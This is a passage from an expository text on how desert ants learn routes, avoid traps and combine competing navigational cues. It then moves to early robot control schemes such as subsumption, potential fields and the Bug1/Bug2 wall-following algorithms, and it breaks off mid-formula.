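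Misiek and colleagues mention two other machines that learned from views with the help of path integration: a robot called Antcar, which homed outdoors after a person had driven it through its learning walks, and a drone that made its learning flights automatically. The Sussex robot controlled its own walks, but a person still carried it back to the nest and reset its path integrator between walks. It also had no dangerous places to learn about, so the experiment tested how attractive memories form, not how a route changes after something goes wrong.

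### One-way routes

Cheng recounts a displacement test in which *Melophorus* ants seemed lost on their own outbound path. In *Ant Navigation*, Wehner, Boyer and colleagues recorded how these ants responded to that path and to their separate route home.

While searching, these ants crossed their outbound routes 41 times but followed them only four times, and then only briefly. They came across their inbound routes, which were further from the release point, 11 times, and in seven cases followed them all the way to the nest. Eleven encounters is a small sample, but the difference from the outbound routes is large. The team tracked 40 ants for three minutes each, and none headed for the nest from where it was.

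The ants' searches still leaned towards where the nest would have been if nobody had moved them, and Wehner and colleagues think the ants got this direction from the skyline of scattered trees. The researchers thought it very unlikely that ants have two separate maps, one for each leg of the trip, because an ant with a map for the trip home should have been able to find a new way to the nest, and these ants found none.

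The familiarity model explains part of this result. An ant walking home along its outbound route faces the opposite way from when it learned the route, so the views don't match. But a searching ant crosses the route at many angles and must sometimes face the feeder. Under the basic model, it should then have followed the route to the food. Baddeley and colleagues suggest feeding the ant's motivation into the network along with the view. A scene on the way to the feeder would then be familiar only to an ant seeking food.

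### Learning without a reward

These models don't explain what makes an ant store a view. *Varieties of visual navigation in insects*, a 2022 review, holds that the learning relies heavily on reinforcement, with food as the reward on the way out and entering the nest as the reward on the way back. Clement (2023), working with Schwarz and Wystrach, tested whether the Iberian desert ant *Cataglyphis velox* needs a reward at all. The study later appeared as *Latent learning without map-like representation of space in navigating ants*. Latent learning means learning without a reward, and in vertebrates researchers usually associate it with building a map.

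The team released ants in the middle of an unfamiliar field and caught them once they were 3 metres from the start. The zero-vector ants wandered for about 21 metres on average before they got that far. The team then put them either in the nest or on another piece of strange ground, and later brought them back to the middle of the field. On this second visit, the ants repeated characteristic bends and loops from their own first path. Ants that had only been to the strange ground did this too, although they hadn't reached the nest or even run down a home vector in between, so they had learned a route that had not taken them to a goal.

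An ant that constantly recalled what it had just stored would mistake every place it had recently passed for part of a known route. The team therefore looked for what triggers recall. They caught ants in the middle of the field several times and released some on the same spot and others at least 1.8 metres away. The moved ants then searched mainly around the middle, where their earlier paths were densest. The others searched further out, as ants normally do the longer they search. Both groups spent the same time in the vial, so the sudden change of view seems to have caused the difference.

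Clement proposes that the ant builds two memories at once, a lasting one that steers it and a temporary one that blocks the lasting one. A sudden change of view or a visit to the nest wipes the temporary memory and lets the lasting one take over. As the ant walks its old route, the temporary memory builds up again and gradually weakens the pull of any stretch the ant repeats. In the simulation, this eventually freed the ant from a loop, although the model had no process for detecting loops.

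Some real ants walked in circles on their second visit, and even after as many as ten releases they didn't learn to walk straight to the edge of the field, where the team would pick them up and take them to the nest. Clement takes this as evidence against a map, since the goal was clearly visible. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the ants may not have known that the edge was a way home, and they could have been avoiding it because ants dislike being caught. The repeated loops are better evidence, since an ant with a map should have no reason to repeat them.

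### A trap in the path

In *Rapid Aversive and Memory Trace Learning during Route Navigation in Desert Ants*, Wystrach, Buehlmann and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a familiar route suddenly becomes a bad one. They placed a feeder 5 metres from a *Melophorus* nest in central Australia. The ants walked out along a raised channel and came home over open ground, and within a day they had settled into fairly direct routes.

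The team had buried a trench across the route, halfway home, and hidden it under a board and sand. The trench was 2 metres long and 10 centimetres wide and deep. Once it was open, ants couldn't see it from outside, and from inside they could see only the sky. It had slippery walls and a floor covered with twigs, and the only way out was a board on the side nearer the nest. The team repeated the experiment in Tunisia with *Cataglyphis fortis*, using an 8-metre route and a trench 4 metres long.

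On the first run with the trap open, all 30 ants fell in. They took from one minute to tens of minutes to get out, and then ran home as usual. After 24 hours of further trips, 17 of 61 ants walked around the end of the trap (4 of 14 Australian ants and 13 of 47 Tunisian ants).

The team followed individual Australian ants to see how this change began. They counted scans, in which an ant stops and turns to look around, as ants do when they are unsure of the way. On the run when they first fell into the trap, 40% of the ants scanned at least once on the stretch before it. On the next run 80% did, and the median number of scans rose from zero to two. Their paths on that stretch also became more winding. Beyond the trap, neither scanning nor winding had increased on the run when they first fell in.

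The extra scans began up to 2 metres before the trap. The ants had therefore learned to distrust views from a few seconds before the fall, rather than views during it. Psychologists call this trace conditioning, and it requires a trace of the earlier view to last until the punishment. Wystrach and colleagues suggest that recently active Kenyon cells keep a chemical or electrical tag for a few seconds, so that when the ant falls, the punishment signal changes the connections of every tagged cell, including those that responded to views from before the edge.

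The ant can then develop a detour without planning it or representing the trap, its length or the two ways round it. On the next trip, the views before the trap are less attractive or even repellent, so the ant slows down, scans and turns aside. Its path wanders, and on some trips it happens to pass the end of the trap. It then gets home over ground it has never used and stores the new views. On later trips it turns away from the old views and moves towards the new ones, until it has a new route.

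The scans are direct evidence for the early part of this account. Wystrach and colleagues left open whether reaching the nest or running down the home vector strengthens the new views. Clement's results suggest that neither may be necessary, if ants store whatever path they take. Local conditions also influenced the direction of the detours. The Australian ants mostly passed on the right, toward which the nest entrance had shifted slightly, and a patch of high vegetation on the left may have repelled them.

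Two further tests showed that the ants were following learned views. The team caught 12 Tunisian ants that had just detoured and put them back at the feeder with no useful home vector, and all 12 detoured again. The team also covered the trap for six Australian ants that had learned a detour, and five of them still took it. Only 1 of 20 ants had followed a similar path before the trap opened. The detour therefore did not depend on detecting the trap.

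### How bad memories build up and fade

The punishment in a trench varies between ants, since some find the exit sooner than others. Freas, Wystrach and colleagues (2022), in *Aversive view memories and risk perception in navigating ants*, controlled the punishment by holding ants in a vial stuffed with grass. They caught 16 *C. velox* ants at the same place on each of ten trips home, held each one for 300 seconds and let it go on. No ant hesitated before that place on the first trip. On the first trip after training, when nobody caught them, they stopped or scanned almost 14 times each on average. After three trips past the place without capture, they hesitated about as little as they had on the first trip.

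Other ants were held at two such places on the same route, for 300 seconds at one and 15 seconds at the other. By the third trip they were clearly hesitating more than at the start at the 300-second place, but at the 15-second place this took until the seventh trip. The memory therefore depends on both how often something bad has happened and how bad it was.

Freas and colleagues also compared a place where the hold was always 150 seconds with one where it was either 1 or 300 seconds at random. The average hold was almost the same, but the ants hesitated less at the unpredictable place. The team found that hesitations on the tenth trip roughly followed

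hesitations = 2.18 ln *t* − 2.47

where *t* is the hold in seconds. This gives about 8.5 for a steady 150 seconds. For the unpredictable place, the average of its values at 1 and 300 seconds is about 3.8, close to the 3.3 that the team observed. An ant could produce this result without estimating risk, by adjusting a single stored value up after a long hold and down after a short one. Its hesitations did move in those directions from trip to trip. The curve rests on only three durations, though, and for a one-second hold it gives a negative number of hesitations.

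Ants in Freas's experiment kept walking through the place they had learned to avoid, so they could learn that it was safe again and the bad memory could fade. The detours may have outlasted the trap because an ant that goes around a covered trench has no chance to learn that it is now safe.

Memories of bad experiences also seem less tied to the direction of travel than routes are. *Resolving conflict between aversive and appetitive learning of views* (Lionetti, Deeti and colleagues, 2023) studied the bull ant *Myrmecia midas*, which walks to a nearby tree at night and returns in the morning. The researchers caught ants in the middle of the route and held them for ten seconds in a dark vial. Each group had 15 ants. Later, 13 ants avoided the place or turned back in the group caught in both directions, 12 in the group caught only on the way out, and 7 in the group caught only on the way home.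 None did in the group that wasn't caught on the route.

Avoidance was more common on the way out than on the way home, whichever way the ants had been going when the team caught them. Perhaps an ant gives up a foraging trip more readily than a trip home, since it can forage another night. The team had expected ants to be most wary when travelling in the direction in which they had been caught, and scanning did depend partly on that direction.

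An ant can also make a detour without earlier punishment. Kambala, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Phobic responses of bull ants (Myrmecia midas) to odours introduced on their foraging route*, brushed a strip of oil across the trunks that bull ants climb. None of the ants crossed tea-tree or lavender oil. About three quarters went around the strip, and the rest turned back to the nest. Nearly half crossed eucalyptus oil, a smell they already knew from the tree. The ants also scanned more before lavender and tea-tree oil. They avoided lavender less when they met it again on later days, so they probably avoided it at first partly because it was new. Unlike the pit trap, the strip had a smell that the ants could detect as they approached, so they didn't need to remember where it was.

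### Why most ants kept falling in

After 24 hours, 44 of the 61 ants still hadn't learned to go round the trench, although the detour was short. If the Australian trench was centred on the direct line home, a path round its end was only about 40 centimetres longer than the 5-metre straight line. For the Tunisian ants, the extra distance was about 90 centimetres. An ant that knew where the trench ended and compared the two routes would be unlikely to choose several minutes among twigs. The failures alone don't rule out planning, though, because an ant that had never found the end couldn't have planned a way round it.

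Some of these ants instead jumped directly onto the exit board, or kept falling in at the same spot and getting out quickly. Wystrach and colleagues noticed that ants that first landed near the exit were more likely to learn to do this. That fits Freas's finding that a short delay leaves a weaker negative memory. It also shows a weakness of learning this way, because an ant may never abandon a route that is only slightly bad.

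Other ants may have had too few chances to find a safe path. Repellent views make an ant turn aside but don't show it where the trench ends, and an ant had to stray a metre or two sideways before it could find a way round. The team didn't control how many trips each ant made in the 24 hours. Long experience of the old route doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, because 5 of the 15 ants that started foraging when the trench was already open learned to go round it, about the same proportion as among the experienced ants.

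The home vector probably also made the detour less likely, since it pointed straight across the trench. The Tunisian team took 13 ants that had just fallen in and released them at the feeder again with their home vectors used up. Two now went round, and others turned before the trench but still fell in again. The ants had apparently learned something about the danger, but their home vectors had partly overridden what they learned. Failure can also change how much weight an ant gives to each cue. Wystrach, Schwarz and colleagues (2019) found this in *Running paths to nowhere*, when they made ants repeat a familiar route without letting them enter the nest.

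## How competing responses are combined into one course

At the trench, an ant's home vector pointed straight ahead while its view memories directed it to one side, but the ant could walk in only one direction. Arbitration is the process that determines how much each active heuristic influences the next movement. It compares only how strong the responses are at that moment, whereas planning compares predictions of where each response would lead.

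### Three schemes for one conflict

Suppose an ant's home vector points to 0° with weight 1, and a familiar view points to 90° with weight 2. Under an override scheme, the responses have a fixed ranking, and the highest-ranking active one takes control. If views rank above home vectors, the ant walks at 90°. If the strongest response wins, the ant also walks at 90°, because 2 is more than 1. Averaging treats each response as an arrow whose length is its weight and adds the arrows together. The sum is 1 unit along 0° and 2 units along 90°, so its direction is

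arctan(2/1) ≈ 63°

(Averaging the bearings as plain numbers doesn't work. The direction midway between 350° and 10° is 0°, but the numbers average to 180°.)

The schemes differ more clearly when the weights change:

| Weight of home vector (0°) | Weight of view (90°) | View overrides | Strongest wins | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 90° | 90° | 63° |
| 2 | 1 | 90° | 0° | 27° |
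| 1 | 0.1 | 90° | 0° | 6° |

An override applies however weak the response is, so even a barely familiar view would steer the ant. If the strongest response alone sets the course, a tiny change in the weights can turn the ant by 90 degrees. Averaging avoids such jumps here, but it can lead to a place that suits neither response, such as the empty ground between two feeders.

Schwarz and colleagues cite experiments on three species of desert ant in which the home vector and the surrounding scene pointed in different directions. All three species took an intermediate course, as averaging predicts.

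### Robots built in layers

The best-known override scheme comes from robotics. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a controller built in layers, each of which adds a complete behaviour. Brooks got the bottom layer working, left it unchanged and added the next layer on top. He called this a subsumption architecture because higher layers can take over the roles of lower ones. In the early 1980s, most mobile robots instead passed their sensor readings through a chain of stages that built a model of the world, planned a course of action and carried it out, so they could do nothing until every stage worked.

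Each layer consists of small modules that send messages to one another along fixed connections and share no memory. A higher layer can suppress a message on its way into a lower module and substitute its own. It can also inhibit a module's output, which blocks the message without replacing it. The lower layer keeps running throughout, so if the higher layer sends nothing, the robot falls back on simpler behaviour.

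Brooks listed eight levels of competence, and the upper ones included building maps and making plans. When he published, he had finished the bottom two levels and part of the third.

Level 0 avoids contact with objects. Twelve sonar sensors around the robot detect nearby surfaces, and one module treats each detected point as a force that pushes the robot away and weakens with the square of the distance. If the sum of these forces is large enough, another module turns the robot and drives it away. A third stops it if something is directly ahead. With only Level 0 running, the robot moved to a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives.

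Level 1 of Brooks's control system makes the robot wander by picking a new heading about every ten seconds. A module called Avoid adds the pull of that heading to the push from the obstacles, and the result replaces the escape command from level 0. Brooks averaged competing responses within a module but let one layer override another.

Level 2 makes the robot explore. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, this layer blocks the wandering and looks for a corridor of free space. The vision software wasn't ready, so Brooks used a sonar-based substitute that usually picked the most distant point in the room. A module called Pathplan, which doesn't compare paths despite its name, then steers towards that point. It stores a direction and a distance, tracks how far the robot has actually moved and sends the required heading to Avoid, much as an ant follows a vector.

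The robot made detours when people walked in front of it but still reached its original target, even when it had to squeeze between obstacles. When a sonar error put the target behind a wall, however, the pull of the target and the push of the wall nearly cancelled, and the robot stopped. After a few seconds, level 2 detected that the robot was idle and began looking for a new corridor. The robot had good persistence but little plasticity when a wall was in the way. It escaped by giving up its target, whereas James's Romeo finds another way to Juliet.

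### Why layers became hard to add

Flynn and Brooks (1987), in *MIT Mobile Robots*, reported that the project had four working robots less than three years after it began. The most ambitious subsumption robot was Herbert, programmed to find soda cans in an office and bring them back. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, called it impressive but very unreliable, and knew of no record that it had completed the whole task without a mistake. No later subsumption robot had matched its abilities.

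Gat suspected that the architecture made complexity hard to manage, and quoted a 1991 critique by Hartley, who had tried it. Higher layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so nobody can design the layers independently. A small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle could mean redesigning the whole controller. Hartley also found that a fixed ranking was sometimes wrong, because a low-level behaviour should sometimes override a higher one. Very similar situations could also call for different responses, depending on context.

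Later work on action selection, the problem of choosing what an agent does next, found the same difficulty in other designs. *Cross paradigm analysis of autonomous agent architecture* notes that setting priorities among interacting modules is difficult in a design that avoids sequences and hierarchies. With ten modules, any of 45 pairs might conflict. But an agent whose central controller focuses its attention may miss dangers and opportunities. *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* compares a system that uses all the available information with one that attends selectively, and argues that handling everything is too complex to be worth it.

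Gat's preferred example was a small robot called Tooth, which looked for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb. Tooth also had layers, but its higher layers gave input to the lower ones instead of replacing their results. It had two tiny processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. Tooth and a similar outdoor robot ran dozens of trials without failing, though Gat acknowledged that Herbert's task was much harder. Tooth's main drawback was that giving it a different task meant rewriting its program.

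The robot Tooth didn't need a planner to pursue one goal reliably. Planners became useful when people wanted the same robot to do different things. To make this possible, three research groups added a slow planner and a sequencer that connects it to the fast reactive behaviours. An ant has a much narrower set of tasks than a general-purpose robot, but it still has to choose between them.

### Motivation, memory and inhibition in a simulated ant

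Cruse and Wehner built a network for an ant that knows two feeding sites and several routes. Its three main parts are a path integrator, a group of units that represent motivations, and a set of independent landmark memories.

Each motivation unit has an activity between 0 and 1, and most units form opposing pairs: forage or stay in the nest, outbound or inbound, source A or source B. The units in a pair inhibit each other, so only one remains active once the network settles. Leaving the nest stimulates the outbound unit, and finding food stimulates the inbound one. The choice between A and B can be random or depend on food quality.

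These units decide which memories can affect the ant. A landmark on the way out to A can steer the ant only while the units for "outbound" and "source A" are both active. In one run, the ant came across an outbound landmark on its way home and walked past it as though it weren't there. The memories don't exchange information, and nothing in the network stores the order of the landmarks. (The ant doesn't learn them either. Cruse and Wehner switched the memories on by hand.)

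Each active memory produces a direction and a strength. The strengths then go through lateral inhibition, in which each response weakens its competitors. The basic inhibitory weight is 0.4, so with two competitors of strengths *s*₁ and *s*₂, the new strength of the first is

*s*₁ − 0.4 *s*₂

or zero if this is negative. With strengths of 1.0 and 0.2, the stronger response drops to 0.92 and the weaker one to zero, because 0.2 − 0.4 is negative. With strengths of 1.0 and 0.9, the results are 0.64 and 0.50, so both survive. The weaker response disappears only if its strength is at most 0.4 times that of the stronger one.

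The network represents each response as an arrow pointing in its direction, multiplies the arrow by the response's new strength, and adds the results. The table shows this calculation for a first response pointing to 0° and a second pointing to 90°.

| Strengths before | Strengths after | Resulting course | Course by plain averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.92 and 0 | 0° | 11° |
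| 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.64 and 0.50 | 38° | 42° |
| 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.20 and 1.60 | 83° | 63° |

Lateral inhibition lies between averaging and letting the strongest response win, because it keeps a compromise between nearly equal responses but removes weak ones. In Cruse and Wehner's simulations, one landmark memory nearly always dominated, partly because the memories fade. The memory of a route landmark has a strength of 1 when the ant sees the landmark, falls to 0.5 over ten steps and drops to zero after 15. If the ant meets a new landmark when the old memory is at 0.5, inhibition reduces the new memory to 0.8 and the old one to 0.1.

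In the network, some cues also override others. Memories of landmarks at the nest or a feeder inhibit memories of landmarks along the route, but not the reverse, and any active landmark memory switches off the path integrator's output. In the conflict between home vector and view, the simulated ant would therefore walk at exactly 90°. Real ants take intermediate courses, which counts against this part of the model.

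The path integrator competes on more equal terms with a generator of random turns, and together they produce the search for the nest. The random turns dominate when the ant is near the expected nest position. As it strays, they weaken and the path integrator pulls it back. Cruse and Wehner let the area where random turns dominate grow with time, so the loops widened. Without a separate procedure for making loops, the resulting searches resembled those of real ants.

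### From an empty feeder to a full one

The same network explains why an ant that finds no food at site A can walk straight to site B. Finding no food lowers the activity of the "source A" unit, which had been inhibiting "source B". The "forage" unit is still active, so "source B" becomes active in place of "source A" and makes the stored position of B available. The path integrator then subtracts the running sum from that position, as in the earlier shortcut example, and steers the ant along the resulting vector.

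The running sum equals A's position because the ant has just walked there, so no part of the network subtracts the stored position of A from that of B. When the ant finds food at B, the inbound unit switches off the memory of B, which leaves a target of zero, and the same circuit steers the ant home.

Cruse and Wehner suggest a test that would distinguish this ant from one with a map. As before, A is 30 metres east of the nest and B is 40 metres north of it. An experimenter catches the ant as it leaves the nest, when its running sum is zero, and puts it down at A, where there is no food. An ant that could subtract one stored position from the other would head north-west to B. The simulated ant would switch its target to B and walk 40 metres due north, ending 30 metres east of B.

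Cruse and Wehner argue that an animal's responses have to come together somewhere because it has only one motor system, so the final sum of directions need not be a central control room like Tolman's. The motivation units are perhaps a better candidate for central control, since they switch whole groups of memories on and off. But they don't store places or predict what the ant would find at B. They respond to an empty feeder by letting the next source take over.

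### A ring of neurons that averages

In *A decentralised neural model explaining optimal integration of navigational strategies in insects*, Sun, Yue and Mangan (2020) propose a circuit that can produce a compromise between the home vector and a view. The circuit is a ring attractor, a ring of neurons that each represent a direction. Nearby neurons excite one another while the ring as a whole inhibits its members, so the activity settles into a single bump.

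Inputs to the ring have the same wave-like form as the home vector in the bee model. For the conflict between 0° and 90°, adding the two waves gives

cos φ + 2 cos(φ − 90°) ≈ 2.24 cos(φ − 63°)

where φ is the direction that each neuron represents. The new peak is at 63°, as in the average of the arrows. In the full model, the ring settles on a peak between its inputs, and a steering circuit turns the ant towards it.

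Sun and colleagues divide visual guidance into two systems. The first, visual homing, brings a displaced ant back to familiar ground using features of the skyline that don't depend on which way the ant is facing. The ant keeps its heading while the scene becomes more familiar and changes direction when it becomes less familiar. This returned simulated ants to their route, but they then wandered back and forth along it. A second system, route following, therefore sets the ant's direction once it is back on the route.

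Away from the route, the ring combines visual homing with the home vector. A longer home vector produces a larger wave, while a neuron driven by visual novelty reduces the vector's influence in familiar places. Sun and colleagues caught simulated ants with home vectors of different lengths and released them all at one spot. The longer the vector, the more closely the ants' course followed its direction. The course also moved towards the vector when they kept the vector the same and released the ants further from the route, where the view was less reliable. Experiments on real ants had found both trends.

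On familiar ground, the model switches to route following and ignores the other two systems. A ring can average directions only if they are measured from the same reference direction, but the home vector uses a compass based on the sky and the model's route following uses one fixed to the surrounding scene. In a run with a full home vector, the simulated ant reached its route after 78 steps, switched back and forth between the two modes for a few steps, and then followed the route to the nest. It behaved similarly without a home vector, except that it briefly mistook other ground for the route.

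Sun and colleagues describe the model as a proof of principle. They used different settings for the two runs, including a higher threshold for switching when the ant had a full home vector. They tested it in only one simulated habitat. Some of the proposed connections are speculative. The model shows that known kinds of insect circuits could combine these responses, but not that one fixed set of weights would do so in every situation.

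### Weighting cues by reliability

The best weights for averaging depend on how much each cue varies. If two cues are independent and unbiased, and their errors follow a bell curve, each should get a weight of

1 / variance

where the variance is the square of the typical error. A view with a typical error of 10° should get four times the weight of a home vector with an error of 20°. The average then has a typical error of about 9°, smaller than that of either cue.

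An ant can come close to this without calculating variances, because the length of its home vector is a useful substitute. If the vector's estimate of the nest's position is off by 1 metre to the side, the direction is wrong by about 6° when the nest is 10 metres away, but by 45° when it is 1 metre away. It therefore makes sense for the ant to trust a long vector more than a short one. The familiarity of the current view can serve the same purpose for visual memories.

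According to Wystrach and colleagues, earlier experiments found that ants give more weight to longer vectors, more familiar views, and views that are unambiguous or recent. These findings are consistent with optimal weighting, but simple rules of thumb would produce the same trends. *A Vector-Based Computational Model of Multimodal Insect Learning Walks* uses such rules for three cues. It weights smell by odour concentration and vision by familiarity, and relies on path integration when both are weak.

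Training also affects the balance. *Early foraging life* describes an experiment by Freas and Cheng on ants that had foraged only within a small arena around the nest. When the researchers moved them 8 metres away, to the opposite side of the nest from the feeder, the ants followed their home vector in the wrong direction. A single walk home from there made no difference. But after the ants had made several training trips home from the release point with no home vector left, they went the right way even when they had a full home vector.

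### A route that keeps failing

The weights in these models depend on what the ant currently senses and on a vector it already keeps. In a 2019 experiment by Wystrach and colleagues, ants also adjusted the weights after repeated failure. The team let *Melophorus* ants run a familiar 10-metre route home, caught them just before the nest and put them back near the feeder with their food, repeating this many times.

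Over the first six runs, the ants weaved from side to side more and stopped to scan more often. Many eventually turned round and ran a long way in the opposite direction, partly because the path integrator kept adding each run to the home vector. An ant that had walked out once had a home vector of zero after its first run home. After six runs, the vector pointed 50 metres back towards the feeder, opposite to the direction indicated by the familiar views.

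The team tested this by letting other ants walk out to the feeder three times before they began the runs home. After six runs, their home vector would have pointed only 30 metres the wrong way, and they weaved and scanned less than the other group. They also seemed to turn back later, though that difference was not statistically significant. The average of two opposing vectors points in the direction of the longer one, so averaging predicts that the ant will turn round once the home vector outweighs the view.

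The growing vector wasn't the whole explanation. The team made ants repeat one section of the route, about 3 metres long, four times. Some repeated the first section and others a later one. Each group then weaved and scanned more in the section it had repeated. The effect was even stronger 24 hours later, and going into the nest once between the repetitions and the test didn't remove it. The stress of capture probably didn't cause this, because ants caught nine times during a single trip home behaved much like ants caught once.

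Wystrach and colleagues conclude that an ant accumulates information about how reliable its route memories have been. The effect was concentrated in the repeated section of the route, whereas a general loss of trust in vision should have affected the whole route. Lowering the value attached to each view that the ant sees without getting home would be enough to explain this. The mushroom bodies could do this locally, without a supervisor that monitors each system and adjusts its weight. The ants turned back sooner in an open landscape than in a cluttered one. The team suggest that the scene changes slowly in the open, so each failure affects the same views for longer.

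### Lost ants that turn back

The behaviour of lost ants is harder to explain with completely independent systems. Wystrach, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Backtracking behaviour in lost ants*, tested about 730 *Melophorus* ants from three nests. They caught ants that had almost reached home and released them at least 50 metres away in unfamiliar surroundings. The ants first headed about 2 metres in the compass direction opposite to the one they had just been running, then began to search. A zero-vector ant in a strange place should search in loops from the start.

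This behaviour, called backtracking, makes sense because an ant that was almost home and suddenly recognises nothing has probably overshot its nest. Ants that had picked up food right beside the nest, and so had no route to reverse, set off in random directions. After a route with a bend, the ants reversed roughly the last leg rather than heading for the feeder, so they remembered the direction of their recent travel, not just where the food was.

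The ants' direction also depended on how far they still had to go when the team caught them. Ants with 4 or 8 metres left followed their home vector. Ants with 1 metre left backtracked, and those with 2 metres left showed no preferred direction.

The team tested whether a short vector was enough to trigger backtracking by making ants run the first half of their 8-metre route twice, which used up their vector without bringing them near the nest. Before releasing them in the unfamiliar place, the team put some down in the middle of the route for 3 to 5 seconds and others close to the nest, with a board covering the entrance. Only the ants that had briefly seen the nest surroundings backtracked. Other ants that had just run past the nest surroundings but still had 4 metres of vector left followed the vector.

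An ant backtracks only when the current scene is unfamiliar, its home vector is short and it has recently seen the surroundings of the nest. It must therefore retain some information from the earlier view, and this information must pass from the visual system to the system that produces backtracking. Researchers had previously supposed that the ant's navigation systems interacted only where they control movement.

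Wystrach and colleagues propose that view-following, path integration, backtracking and search are all active in the ant all the time, and that the current situation changes how much each contributes. Search has a constant but weak influence, so it takes over when the others have little information to use. They describe the weights they give these responses as rough. They didn't conclude that the ant has a map. Ants look at the area around their nest more than any other place, so it is probably the most familiar scene they know. A short-term memory of how familiar the last few views were would be enough to indicate that the nest had been close. The connection between the systems would then carry only a level of familiarity, not a place.

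Other ants respond to different signs that they are lost. *Multimodal interactions in insect navigation* reports that ants from featureless ground search in random directions, while ants from visually rich places backtrack. Some species that follow scent trails also backtrack, including *Formica obscuripes*, the subject of *Directed retreat and navigational mechanisms in trail following Formica obscuripes*. *Combining social and private information* compares its triggers for backtracking with those of a desert harvester ant. The harvester ant, which doesn't rely on landmarks, backtracks when its home vector is near zero and it has lost the trail. *Formica obscuripes* also learns landmarks, and it backtracks only if the scene is unfamiliar and the scent is absent.

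## How local rules get a traveller around obstacles

Averaging competing responses gives an ant a sensible course when its home vector and a familiar view indicate directions 90° apart. Averaging works badly in front of a wall, where one response points at the goal and the other directly away from it. Brooks's robot stalled for this reason when a sonar error put its target behind a wall, and later robots that added forces in the same way got stuck in dead ends.

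### Why summed forces fail in a dead end

Roboticists call this approach a potential field method. Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, describe the version they ran on CARMEL, a 125-kilogram robot that could travel at 0.8 metres per second. The robot keeps a grid of its surroundings and steers in the direction of

*R* = *T* + Σ *F*ᵢ

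Here *T* is an arrow of constant length that points to the target, and *F*ᵢ is an arrow that points away from occupied grid cell *i*. The length of *F*ᵢ is

*k* *W*² *C*ᵢ / *d*ᵢ²

where *d*ᵢ is the distance to the cell, *C*ᵢ is how certain the robot is that something occupies it, *W* is the robot's width and *k* sets how strongly obstacles repel.

Suppose a robot travelling east enters a U-shaped wall that opens to the west, and its target lies beyond the closed end. The two arms of the U push the robot equally from north and south, so it stays on the midline. The target pulls it east with strength 1, and the closed end pushes it back west with strength 1/*d*², where *d* is the distance to the closed end in metres. At 2 metres the push is only 0.25, so the robot keeps going. At 1 metre the two forces cancel, and the robot stops or rocks back and forth around that point. A nudge forward makes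 the push stronger than the pull, and a nudge back makes it weaker, so the robot returns to the same spot either way.

The name "potential field" comes from another way to picture the forces, as slopes in a landscape with its lowest point at the target and a peak at each obstacle. The robot always heads downhill, and the spot inside the U is a local minimum, meaning a hollow that isn't the target. Like the marble in its bowl, the robot keeps heading for the bottom of that hollow, even though the target is elsewhere.

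Koren and Borenstein found three other faults. Both sides of a doorway push the robot back, so it may turn away from a gap it could fit through. A break in a wall alongside CARMEL made it swing from side to side. In a narrow corridor, a wall that jutted in slightly made CARMEL swing wildly and collide, although it adjusted smoothly to the same change in a wider corridor. Sensor errors didn't cause these faults, because the team had switched off the sensors and entered the obstacles into the grid by hand. Their analysis showed that a robot is more likely to swing like this if it moves fast or responds slowly. They suspected that other researchers had missed the problem by using simulations or very slow robots.

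Extra rules can free a robot from a dead end, but Koren and Borenstein expected them to produce inefficient routes. They preferred that a planner take over whenever the robot's path showed it was trapped, and eventually abandoned potential fields. Two other researchers had already worked out how long the routes from such rules could get.

### Following the wall

In *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987) asked how little information a robot needs to be sure of reaching its target. Their imaginary robot has its own coordinates and the target's, and detects an obstacle only by touching it. It can head straight for the target, follow a wall or stop. The robot never predicts where a path would lead, although they called their rules path planning.

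The obvious rule is to head for the target, follow any wall you hit and leave it as soon as the way to the target is clear. *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls, 2018) lists this rule as Com, short for "common sense". Com fails in the U as well. The robot hits the closed end, turns left and follows the wall to the corner, then starts west along the inside of the northern arm. The target is now behind it and the first few steps in that direction are clear, so the robot leaves the wall, hits the closed end again and repeats the loop forever.

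The two rules that Lumelsky and Stepanov proved to work, Bug1 and Bug2, are stricter about when to leave.

**Bug1**

1. Head straight for the target, and stop on reaching it.
2. On hitting an obstacle, follow its boundary all the way round to the point of contact, and store the boundary point nearest to the target.
3. Return to that nearest point by the shorter way along the boundary. If the straight line from there to the target runs into the same obstacle, stop, because the target is out of reach. Otherwise go back to step 1.

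**Bug2**

1. Head for the target along the straight line that joins the start to the target, and stop on reaching it.
2. On hitting an obstacle, turn left and follow its boundary.
3. On meeting the line again at a point nearer to the target than the point of contact, leave the boundary and go back to step 1, provided that the obstacle doesn't block the line there. If the robot returns to the point of contact without finding such a point, stop, because the target is out of reach.

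Both rules get the robot out of the U. Under Bug2, the robot follows the inside of the northern arm away from the target, rounds the tip and comes back along the outside. It meets the line again behind the closed end and continues to the target.

### Why the rules finish, and how far the robot walks

The proof for Bug1 depends on distances to the target. Let *D* be the distance from the start, *d*(*H*₁) the distance from the point where the robot hits its first obstacle and *d*(*L*₁) the distance from the point where it leaves. Then

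*D* ≥ *d*(*H*₁) > *d*(*L*₁) > *d*(*H*₂) > *d*(*L*₂) > …

The robot leaves each obstacle at the point nearest to the target and then moves closer still, so it can never hit that obstacle again. It also never hits an obstacle at a point farther than *D* from the target. Lumelsky and Stepanov assume that any circle contains only a finite number of obstacles, so eventually there are no new ones for the robot to hit.

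The length of the path, *P*, also has a limit:

*P* ≤ *D* + 1.5 Σ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the perimeter of obstacle *i*, and the sum covers every obstacle at least partly within distance *D* of the target. The straight stretches add up to at most *D*. At each obstacle, the robot makes one full circuit and then goes at most halfway round again to reach the nearest point.

Choosing the shorter way back is the only step in Bug1 that resembles planning, because the robot compares two routes before taking one. The robot would still reach the target without this step. But if it always turned left, it might have to make almost two full circuits of the obstacle, so the worst-case limit would rise from 1.5 circuits to 2.

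For Bug2, the limit is

*P* ≤ *D* + ½ Σ *n*ᵢ *p*ᵢ

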